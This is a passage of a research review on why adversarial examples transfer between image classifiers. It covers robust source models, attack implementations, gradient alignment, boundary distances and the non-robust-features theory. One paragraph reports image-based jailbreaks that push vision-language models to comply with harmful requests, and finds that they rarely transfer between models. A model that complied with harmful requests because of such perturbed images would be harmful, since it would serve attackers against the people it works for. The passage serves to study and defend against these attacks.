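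Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that adversarially trained, or robust, models are better sources of both untargeted and targeted adversarial examples. They reasoned that the fragile patterns ordinary networks use are often small parts of larger patterns that people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. A perturbation that changes the larger pattern should therefore mislead many models.

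Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested robust sources on a larger scale. They assembled standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. To test transfer, they used small models from four families as sources and eight larger models as targets, with both versions of each. They changed each colour value in 2,000 ImageNet photographs by at most 16 levels.

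The next table gives the targets' average accuracy. The clean accuracies are averages of the figures Awad and colleagues report for each target, and the last column is the drop in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| Source | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 80% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 66% |
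| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 25% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 58% |

Adversarial examples made on robust models transferred better than those made on standard models to both robust and standard targets, but the advantage was much larger against robust ones. Against standard targets, it was only about six percentage points, and it reversed in some closely related pairs. For instance, examples from the standard DenseNet121 reduced the standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, while examples from the robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 11.95%. The advantage also reversed between the smallest and largest EfficientNets tested and between a small and a larger vision transformer.

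Among the standard targets, the switch to robust convolutional sources made the most difference to ViT-Base, a vision transformer. Its accuracy averaged 52.4% on examples from the three standard convolutional sources but only 34.7% on examples from their robust versions, almost as low as the 33.9% on examples from a standard vision transformer.

Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to robust models relying on more meaningful parts of an image. They mapped which pixels influenced two versions of DenseNet121 on a picture of an ostrich. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, and the standard version on feather texture and background. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument, but a few such maps can't establish the cause.

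### How much adversarial training helps

Awad and colleagues used a perturbation limit of only two levels for adversarial training. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, varied this limit while keeping the source's architecture and training procedure the same. They used six published versions of ResNet-50, one standard and five adversarially trained, to attack Swin-B, a vision transformer. The attacks could change each value by up to 16 levels.

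They also tested *input diversity*, which many later transfer attacks include by default. At each step, the attack randomly shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

| Training limit, in levels | Transfer without input diversity | Transfer with input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
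| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Training with a limit of half a level more than doubled transfer, while a limit of eight levels gave almost no advantage over standard training. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but the effect was much larger here.

Input diversity improved transfer from the standard source model and reduced it from all five robust ones. In a separate test against four architectures, it raised the average transfer rate for a standard ResNet-50 from 44.0% to 58.6% and lowered it for a robust one from 76.0% to 65.7%. As a possible explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that random resizing averages out noise in a standard model's gradient but also shifts the gradient away from its best direction. Robust models would have little noise to remove, so only the shift would matter.

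The advantage of robust sources doesn't hold on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, without input diversity, Jiang and Chen found transfer rates of 83.9% from a standard ResNet-18 but only 29.1% and 24.9% from two robust sources. A claim that robust models make better sources is therefore incomplete without the dataset and the strength of the adversarial training.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

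Transfer rates also depend on how the attack is implemented. Jiang and Chen measured transfer from the same robust ResNet-50 to Swin-B using an attack of the same name in two software libraries, and got 68.6% with one and 42.2% with the other. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. Two papers could therefore report rates 26 points apart even if their models were identical.

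The 2026 review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* criticises the lack of a standard way to evaluate attacks designed to transfer between models. It compares more than a hundred published attacks under the same settings and finds that some fail to beat established baselines. It concludes that some earlier studies may not have made fair comparisons.

Their results show that transfer depends heavily on the choice of attack. With ResNet-50 as the source and pixel changes limited to 16 levels, a basic iterative attack fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time. An attack that searches for perturbations that still work after further small changes fooled it 87.8% of the time. Both attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself more than 99% of the time, so success on the source gave almost no indication of how well an attack would transfer.

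The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but it transferred to VGG-16 at a rate of 54.6%, higher than the basic iterative attack. The size of the distortion may explain part of this. Both attacks have the same limit per value, but the one-step method moves nearly every value by the full 16 levels, while an iterative attack can reverse some of its earlier changes and leave many values closer to where they started.

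A low transfer rate between two models may therefore only mean that the attack was a poor test of transfer. A high rate is better evidence that the models share weaknesses, provided that noise of the same size doesn't cause similar errors.

### A task with very little transfer

In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested eight classifiers that decide whether a ballot bubble is blank or filled, including a linear SVM, convolutional networks, a vision transformer called CaiT and networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. The attack, ADBA, used only the source classifier's labels to estimate where they changed. It could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, and the researchers printed and scanned the altered images before testing them.

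Adversarial images made for one of the networks that use stored examples fooled ResNet20, a convolutional network, in only 3 of 500 cases (0.6%). Several other pairs of models had no transfer, while images made for the SVM fooled CaiT 40.8% of the time. The 0.6% is a poor measure of cross-model generalisation because printing and scanning had removed most of the perturbation's effect before the images reached ResNet20. Even the source network labelled all of its own adversarial images correctly after this process.

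Acharya and colleagues also report more informative figures for transfer without printing, at a limit of eight levels. The SVM misclassified half of the examples computed on it, but six of the seven other classifiers labelled all of them correctly. The highest transfer rate between any two models was 3.4%, excluding the seventh classifier as a target.

The seventh classifier misclassified exactly 50% of the examples from every source, at both limits, with and without printing. Half of the images were blank and half were filled, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would also be wrong 50% of the time. The result is probably due to a fault in the test rather than transfer.

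The ballot results show that accurate models trained for the same task don't always share adversarial examples. The attack may be partly responsible, since examples that only just cross the source model's decision boundary also transferred poorly in 2013. The task may also matter, because telling a blank bubble from a filled one is much simpler than recognising a thousand kinds of object, and a model can do it using several different cues.

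### Vision-language models

Transfer also often fails between vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that images optimised to make one such model comply with harmful requests usually didn't work on others. A follow-up in 2025 compared attacks in data space, which change the input, with attacks in representation space, which change a model's internal description of the input. Two models can receive the same pixels or words but encode them differently, so a change that depends on one model's encoding may not affect another. On this account, image attacks on vision-language models behave more like representation-space attacks, because the image influences the reply through an internal encoding that the language part of the model has learned to use. These models also usually differ in both design and training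 data, so a failure to transfer can't be attributed to either alone.

### Which comparisons hold the training data fixed

Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks and the eight ballot classifiers are the clearest cases of models trained on the same images. The twelve networks differ only in the random seed. The ballot classifiers differ in architecture and in training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

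The tests on ImageNet models control the data less strictly. The networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* and those tested by Su and colleagues were all trained on ImageNet, but by different teams, which may have cropped, resized or otherwise altered the photographs differently. The transfer rates therefore combine the effects of architecture, random initialisation and training procedure. Awad and colleagues trained the robust models themselves but downloaded the standard ones, so the two groups may differ in more than adversarial training.

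Jiang and Chen's series of ResNet-50 source models isolates the training method better, since only the strength of the adversarial training changes. But adversarial training replaces the original images with perturbed ones, so the training inputs aren't completely fixed. Clarifai's training data are unknown, so its errors can't be used as separate evidence for cross-model or cross-training-set generalisation.

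## Measurements of gradients and decision boundaries

Transfer rates don't explain why adversarial examples fool a second model, so researchers have looked for a reason by comparing the directions in which small changes raise two models' losses and measuring how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. Much of this work responds to a conjecture at the end of the 2013 paper.

### Rare but dense

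Szegedy et al. suggested that adversarial examples could be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image because they are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a fraction between any two numbers, however close, but a number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certainly not a fraction. Szegedy et al. also described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They offered density only as a possible explanation and wrote that they did not know how often adversarial examples appear.

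The comparison with the rational numbers can't hold literally. A network's output probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if it clearly favours a wrong label for one image, it also favours that label for every image within some small distance. An adversarial example therefore lies in a region with some volume, whereas every fraction has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. These regions could still be tiny and scattered, but that would make transfer hard to explain, because two networks trained separately would need to have them in the same places.

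The 2013 paper's other theoretical contribution, the limits on how far each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs, doesn't help with this. If φₖ is the function that layer k computes, Szegedy and colleagues looked for a number Lₖ such that, for every input a and change r,

‖φₖ(a + r) − φₖ(a)‖ ≤ Lₖ ‖r‖

Most of AlexNet's layers multiply their input by a matrix and then set negative results to zero. The matrix can't stretch any vector by more than its largest singular value, and setting negative numbers to zero never moves two outputs further apart, so the largest singular value can serve as Lₖ.

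This calculation gives an upper limit on how strongly one network responds to a change in its input. Two networks could both be very sensitive, but to entirely different changes. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the limits are not an attempt to explain why adversarial examples generalise across hyperparameters or training sets.

### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, not because they are too irregular. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which computes a score w · x by multiplying each of the n pixel values in x by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If m is the average magnitude of the weights, the score shifts by

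ε × m × n

The limit on each pixel doesn't depend on the image's size, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. On MNIST, where n is 784, a change of 0.1 per pixel shifts the score by 78.4m. If the signs were random, as in noise, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be only about 2.8m for weights of equal magnitude.

Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large shift in the score, but the label changes only if the shift exceeds the image's margin. A large shift may not be enough, because the score of the unaltered image is also a sum over n pixels and may be large too.

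Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks, reasoning that designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. They noted that even sigmoid networks operate mostly in the nearly straight middle part of the S-shaped curve. If networks are nearly linear, one step computed from the gradient should fool them. The fast gradient sign method produced error rates of 99.9% for a softmax classifier on MNIST, with a change of 0.25 per pixel, and 87.15% for a convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10, with a change of 0.1.

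Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because a perturbation only has to point partly in the direction that raises the loss and be long enough. To illustrate this, they took an image of a 4 and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores as they moved the image along one adversarial direction. The scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets, though the plot covers only one image and one direction. If two networks each have broad adversarial regions, an example that fools one has a fair chance of falling inside the other's.

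### The class-agreement test

Broad regions could explain why two models both make an error, but not why they often choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set, which would explain transfer across models. They added that, because learning algorithms generalise, this classifier has roughly the same weights when trained on different parts of the data, which would explain transfer across training sets.

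Their test of the idea compared the wrong digits that different models gave on MNIST. When a softmax classifier and a deep maxout network both made an error, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of their shared errors. Of all the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit to 54.6% and the RBF network to 16.0%. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives transfer rates of about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network.

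The linear explanation predicts the softmax classifier's higher agreement. But the RBF network's agreement of 54.3% is also well above chance, and the RBF network chose the softmax classifier's digit 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. Some of the agreement may instead arise because certain digits are easy to confuse, which the test didn't control for. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that transfer.

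The test also varied only the model, not the training images, so it provides no evidence for the claim that the weights are stable across training subsets. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, later illustrated that claim with the weights of two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s. The weights look similar, but Goodfellow gives no measure of their similarity. Papernot and colleagues found a transfer rate of more than 94% between logistic regressions trained on separate data, which also suggests that the weights are stable, although the perturbations were large.

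The weights are probably less stable when regularisation is weak. The weights of Tanay and Griffin's least regularised linear classifier looked like random noise, and such noise could easily differ from one training set to the next.

### Two linear classifiers

The geometry that explains one-way transfer also shows how similar two models must be for a lengthened perturbation to transfer. If two linear classifiers have weight vectors of the same length and both label an image correctly by the same margin, the image lies at the same distance d from both boundaries. The cosine of the angle between the weight vectors is denoted ρ.

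The shortest perturbation that fools the first classifier moves the image only ρd towards the second boundary, so it falls short unless ρ is 1, even if the two classifiers are almost identical. If the attacker makes the perturbation k times as long, it moves the image kρd towards the second boundary and succeeds once

kρ ≥ 1

The next table gives the required lengthening for several cosines. The last column assumes a minimum distortion of 0.06, about the average for the sigmoid networks of 2013.

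| Cosine ρ | Angle | Lengthening needed | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 1.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 1.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 3.33 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 10 | 0.6 |

In their test across disjoint training sets, Szegedy and colleagues lengthened the perturbations by a factor of about 1.67. If the networks had flat boundaries and equal margins, the amplified examples would transfer when the cosine ρ was at least 0.6. Nearly all of them transferred between networks trained on the same images, and half or fewer between networks trained on different ones. Under those assumptions, ρ would usually have been above 0.6 in the first case and often below it in the second.

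In practice, margins differ between models, so a minimum-distortion example can transfer when the target model's boundary is closer to the original input than the source model's. This is probably why a few of these examples transferred in Szegedy et al. (2013).

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) contains a theorem of the same kind. A Rashomon set is a set of models that fit the data about equally well. For linear models trained with losses that depend on the margin, the theorem directly relates how well an attack transfers between models to how similar the models are. In the experiments, the researchers attacked the best model for a dataset and then looked for the model that did best on the attacked data. The stronger the attack, the less this model's predictions resembled those of the original.

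### Counting adversarial directions

Goodfellow and colleagues had followed one direction at a time. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many independent directions lead to an error. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, so the number of perturbations equals the dimension of the space they span.

The method uses Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the image, and the attacker may use perturbations of length ε. A perturbation reaches the boundary only if the cosine of its angle with the direct route is at least D/ε. For directions at right angles to one another, the squares of these cosines can't add up to more than 1. The number of directions that work is therefore at most

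(ε / D)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a set of this size always exists and show how to construct it. In place of the distance D, which they did not know in advance, they used the increase in loss needed for an error, divided by the length of the gradient. They tried several values for that increase and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations.

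In the formula, the number of directions depends heavily on the permitted length. There is one direction at exactly the minimum length, two at 1.67 times the minimum, and 25 at five times the minimum. Tramèr and colleagues used a length of 5, which on MNIST is a distortion of 5/28 = 0.179, about three times the average minimum distortion in the 2013 paper.

They ran the count on a pair of fully connected networks and a pair of convolutional networks, with different designs within each pair. The figures below are averages over test images.

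| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Share that transferred | 56% | 15% |
| Transfer rate when using one direction | 94% | 69% |
| Random perturbations from the space that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations from the space that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

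For the fully connected pair, the shared adversarial space has about 25 dimensions out of 784, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. The convolutional networks shared only about two directions on average, but the random perturbations still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time. A mixture of the directions can align more closely with the gradient than any single direction does, which may be why the mixtures worked better.

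Tramèr and colleagues changed the networks' design but did not compare different training sets. Their counts are therefore evidence about generalisation across models, but do not show how many adversarial directions would still work on a network trained on different data.

### How straight the path is

Both the linear explanation and the counting method assume that a network behaves almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version. A network whose units set negative values to zero is piecewise linear, so its slope changes only where the input crosses from one piece to another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to find every such crossing along a straight line. The researchers found that the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version passed through many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. They concluded that this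 falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

The crossings rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which one linear function covers the whole path. But the number of crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes. A line can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly the same, and Goodfellow and colleagues only needed the slope to stay useful for long enough.

Tramèr and colleagues got more direct evidence from a second attack, which searched only the piece containing the original image, where the network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of test images, but only 17% of these examples transferred to another network, compared with 95% for a gradient step of length 5. The examples that transfer mostly come from longer steps, over which the network is only roughly linear.

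### The distance between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. From each MNIST test image, they moved in a straight line until the first model's label changed, and recorded the distance. They then measured the distance for the second model along the same line and took the difference. They did this for lines towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the first model puts in another class.

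For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image, on all three kinds of line. For example, a logistic regression's boundary lay about 4 units from the image in the direction of the nearest image of another class, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of that boundary. Different kinds of models therefore have boundaries close together even in directions that no attacker chose. However, the boundaries lay much further apart in adversarial directions computed on a support vector machine (SVM), which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the way their SVM handled ten classes.

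For two neural networks, the average distance to the source network's decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. On the distortion scale in Szegedy et al. (2013), these values are about 0.059 and 0.011. The distance to the boundary is almost the same as the average minimum distortions for the sigmoid networks, which were 0.058 to 0.065.

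A perturbation that only just crosses the source model's boundary may therefore stop short of the target's, but a slightly longer one will usually cross both. Going by the averages, a length of 1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96 is enough, which is 1.2 times the minimum needed to cross the source's boundary. The attack took steps of length 5, which went well past the target's boundary. The amplified perturbations of 2013, with a length of 2.8, would also have crossed it.

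When the target had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63 and the total needed rose to 2.27, still less than half the length of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this training barely moves the boundary. It mainly makes the gradient less useful to an attacker with full access, so examples computed on an undefended network can still fool the trained one.

In the example with two linear classifiers, the gap along the source's direction is d/ρ − d. At a distance d of 1.64, a gap of 0.32 would correspond to a cosine ρ of about 0.84, and a gap of 0.63 to about 0.72. These equivalents are rough because the measurements are averages and record the gap without its sign, so they include images for which the target's boundary was nearer.

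The distances in the two studies may be similar partly by coincidence, because Tramèr and colleagues used different networks and found their directions with a single gradient step, while Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation towards a chosen label. Tramèr and colleagues' measurements fit the near-complete transfer of amplified examples between the two networks that shared training images. They don't explain the much lower transfer rates between networks with separate training images, because Tramèr and colleagues did not vary the data.

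Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that two models have close decision boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which two accurate models are both vulnerable to adversarial examples but don't share them.

### Nearly orthogonal gradients on ImageNet

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that the gradients of different ImageNet networks at the same image are nearly orthogonal. Averaged over images, the cosine between two networks' gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the ten pairs. Even among the three ResNets, which differ only in depth, it was no higher than 0.04. If the networks all resembled one linear classifier, their gradients should point in similar directions, so the researchers concluded that the linear explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, doesn't hold for these models.

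Yet a single step along one network's gradient, with a distortion of about 23.5 levels, caused errors in the other networks 75% to 93% of the time. This is less contradictory than it looks, for two reasons.

These networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.02 is small but not negligible. The measured cosines are roughly 4 to 15 times as large as the random value.

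The perturbations were also very large. With a cosine of 0.02, a distortion of 23.5 levels moves the image as far along the target's gradient as a direct perturbation of about 0.5 levels would. The smallest perturbations in the study, at 1.2 to 1.6 levels, fooled their source networks every time. The attack did not search for the minimum, so 0.5 levels might be enough for many images. The low cosines are strong evidence against nearly identical weights, but a small shared component multiplied by a large distortion could still cause much of the transfer.

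The researchers also plotted the networks' decision boundaries around one photograph of an anemone fish. They moved the image in a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random orthogonal direction, and recorded each network's label at every point. The regions where the five networks recognised the fish had very similar outlines. All of them were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, although that gradient was nearly orthogonal to those of the other networks. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, so two networks could have different gradients at the image and still have boundaries in similar places further out.

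Other details of the plot fit the measured transfer rates:

- VGG-16's region had a small hole near the original image that the other networks' regions lacked. A short perturbation ending in that hole would fool VGG-16 alone, as most of the small perturbations did.
- The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets, but further out the networks' labels differed.
- Each network used only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, which helps to explain why a single gradient step almost never produces a label chosen in advance.

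Moving the image against VGG-16's gradient also reached the decision boundary much sooner than moving it in the random direction, although in a simple linear picture this should make the network more certain of the right label. These results come from one photograph and a two-dimensional slice of a 150,528-dimensional space, so they illustrate how gradients and boundaries can differ but don't establish how often they do.

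### Gradient similarity in later models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found little agreement between the gradients of standard networks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, they compared four standard ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones of similar designs. They reduced each gradient to a map that marks every colour value as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive. The maps of the standard networks were noisy and agreed only weakly. Those of the adversarially trained networks concentrated on the meaningful parts of the picture, even when the architectures differed.

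Their transfer rates follow the same pattern, though all are low because the attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 levels. A basic iterative attack on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks 2.8% of the time on average. The same attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled three other adversarially trained networks 4.5% of the time. The second rate is a larger share of what was possible, since even with full access the attack fooled those three networks only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Between the standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, transfer was 0.4% in one direction and 5.6% in the other, so sharing an architecture was not enough to produce high transfer.

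Gradient similarity doesn't always predict which models transfer best. *FlyHack* (2026) reports measurements on 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, whose connections follow the real brain's wiring, and on six ordinary convolutional networks. The next table compares pairs of fly models with pairs of convolutional networks of the same size but different random seeds.

| | Fly models | Convolutional networks |
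|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between gradients | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Transfer at each source's own minimum size | 15% | 29% |
| Transfer at a fixed size | 61% | 50% |

The fly models had more similar gradients than the convolutional models, but their perturbations transferred less at minimum size and more when all the perturbations had the same size. The convolutional figures are based on only 24 outcomes, and the researchers treat them as descriptive. Still, transfer rose considerably for both kinds of model when the perturbations were larger than the minimum needed to change the source model's prediction, as the example with two linear classifiers predicts.

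### Gradient alignment and separate training data

Demontis and colleagues derived the connection between gradients and transfer. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the source's and target's losses at an image. An attacker who knows only the source takes a step of length ε along g₁. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that step, it rises by

ε ‖g₂‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. An attacker with full access would step along g₂ and raise the loss by ε‖g₂‖. The ratio of the two is cos θ, so with a cosine of 0.6, a transferred attack does 60% as much damage to the target's loss as a direct one.

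The formula separates two factors that a transfer rate combines. The length of g₂ measures how sensitive the target is to attacks from any source, and the cosine measures how well the source substitutes for that target. A sensitive target may therefore have a high error rate on transferred examples even if its gradient is poorly aligned with the source's.

Demontis and colleagues checked this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training each target on 5,900 images and each source on 5,900 different ones. When a source and target had better-aligned gradients, their perturbations were also more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to the success of a direct one. Both correlations were statistically significant. The main findings also held for an Android malware detector, with attacks that altered up to 30 features per app.

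For their third measure, they trained each kind of source on ten different training sets and recorded how much its loss at the same image varied between them. Sources whose loss varied more produced examples that transferred less well. The loss of strongly regularised models varied less, which helps explain why they are better sources at equal perturbation sizes. If a model's loss changes greatly when the training images change, the best perturbation for one version depends on the particular images it was trained on and may work poorly on another version. Examples from strongly regularised sources transferred about as well when the sources were trained on a fifth as many images.

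Gradient alignment doesn't explain every case. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradient, yet small perturbations computed on most of the other models fooled them on the digit images. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, which an attack had raised from 0 to 0.028. A perturbation that changes nearly every pixel slightly is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in each tree. In the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features, random forests were much harder to fool.

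The experiments by Demontis and colleagues come closest to explaining why adversarial examples generalise across training sets, because they trained the source and target models on separate images. Their results show that gradient alignment predicts transfer when the training data differ. However, they did not also train source models on the targets' images, so the results don't show how much the change of data reduces alignment.

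## Experiments that train new models on adversarial perturbations

Gradient alignment predicts which examples transfer, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on different images should have aligned gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the labels of new images, although people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Different networks learn similar patterns from such photographs, so a perturbation that reverses the patterns misleads more than one network. To test this, the team trained new networks on adversarial images that a person would consider mislabelled.

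### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above 0, if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *γ-robustly useful* if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst allowed perturbation δ to every image:

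average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ

A useful, *non-robust* feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. It helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can perturb them so that the feature indicates the wrong label.

For a linear feature f(x) = w · x + b, a perturbation of length ε can lower y · f(x) by at most ε‖w‖, so its average can fall from ρ to ρ − ε‖w‖. The feature is non-robust once ε‖w‖ exceeds ρ. A feature is therefore easy to reverse if it correlates weakly with the label (small ρ) and changes sharply with the pixels (large ‖w‖).

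The averages are over the whole distribution the images come from, not over one training set, so a coincidence that holds only among the training images doesn't count as useful.

### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary ResNet-50. For each training image, they chose a class t and computed a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as t. They then labelled the altered image t, trained a new network only on these altered images, and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

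They chose the new label t in two ways. With random relabelling, an image's visible content does not predict its new label. With fixed relabelling, each class gets the label of the next class on the list, so every bird is labelled "cat" and every deer is labelled "dog". Visible content then predicts the new label very well, but a network that relies on it will be wrong on the test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
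|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The perturbations had a length of at most 0.5. For a 32 × 32 image with three colour channels, that is a distortion of 0.009, or a little over two levels on the 256-level scale. A network that had only seen birds labelled "cat" learned to recognise real cats from changes of this size.

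Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. Accuracy on it has to be compared with a different baseline, because 118 of the 203 categories are dogs. A classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if every category had equally many test images. Neither kind of relabelling would train a model to do this, so the 64.4% is still evidence of learning, but the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

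Two checks support the conclusion that the new network learned from the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random relabelling and 5.8% with fixed relabelling. They also scored the networks trained with fixed relabelling against test labels shifted the same way as the training labels. The network trained on perturbations from the adversarially trained source network got 65.5% by this measure, so it had mostly learned the visible content. The one trained on perturbations from the ordinary source network got only 16.2%, against 43.7% with the correct labels, so it mostly used the almost invisible perturbations rather than the visible content.

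One objection to the relabelling experiment is that the second network merely copies the first, since the perturbations come from the first network's gradients and carry information about what it learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out copying weights. They add that copying features is their hypothesis, and that the copied features would not help on ordinary test images unless they were useful there. This answers the objection as far as the features' usefulness is concerned, but the second network still depends on the first, so the experiment alone can't show that two networks trained separately would choose the same features.

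### Learning and transfer in five architectures

To connect features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-relabelling images made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. The examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images. The same held when they counted only the examples that the target network assigned the chosen label.

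One would expect this correlation if both results depend on how readily an architecture uses the ResNet-50's non-robust features. But it is based on five points, and other differences between the architectures could affect both measurements.

### What the theory implies for the 2013 findings

If non-robust features belong to the data distribution, they would explain both of Szegedy et al.'s claims. Networks of different designs can learn the same useful patterns from the same images, so adversarial examples should generalise across models. Two disjoint samples from one distribution also contain the same useful patterns, so adversarial examples should generalise across training sets. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation also accounts for both claims, but it attributes this generalisation to the near-linearity of the networks.

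Ilyas and colleagues state the second implication: classifiers trained on independent samples are likely to use similar non-robust features. None of the experiments above tested this, because the relabelled images are altered copies of the first network's own training images. The closest thing to new data is CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected *test* set, on which the networks trained with random and fixed relabelling scored 55% and 44%. The learned patterns therefore hold beyond the original collection and are not just coincidences of the training images, but a network trained on other images might not rely on them to the same extent.

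The 2013 results suggest that it might not, because amplified examples transferred much less often between networks trained on different halves of MNIST than between networks trained on the same half. The theory explains why they still did better than noise but does not account for the size of the drop. Perhaps networks also use patterns specific to their own training images, or perhaps 30,000 digits are too few to determine how much weight each faint pattern should get. A direct test would compute perturbations on a network trained on one half of a dataset, then compare how well a new network learns from them with how often they fool a network trained on the other half.

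### Robust features in the perturbations

With random relabelling, some of the new network's accuracy may come from features that people can see. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because this change can't reverse its sign. But random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, so moving it even 0.1 towards t creates a weak new correlation that a network can learn. Fixed relabelling prevents this, because each robust feature still strongly indicates the original class after the perturbation.

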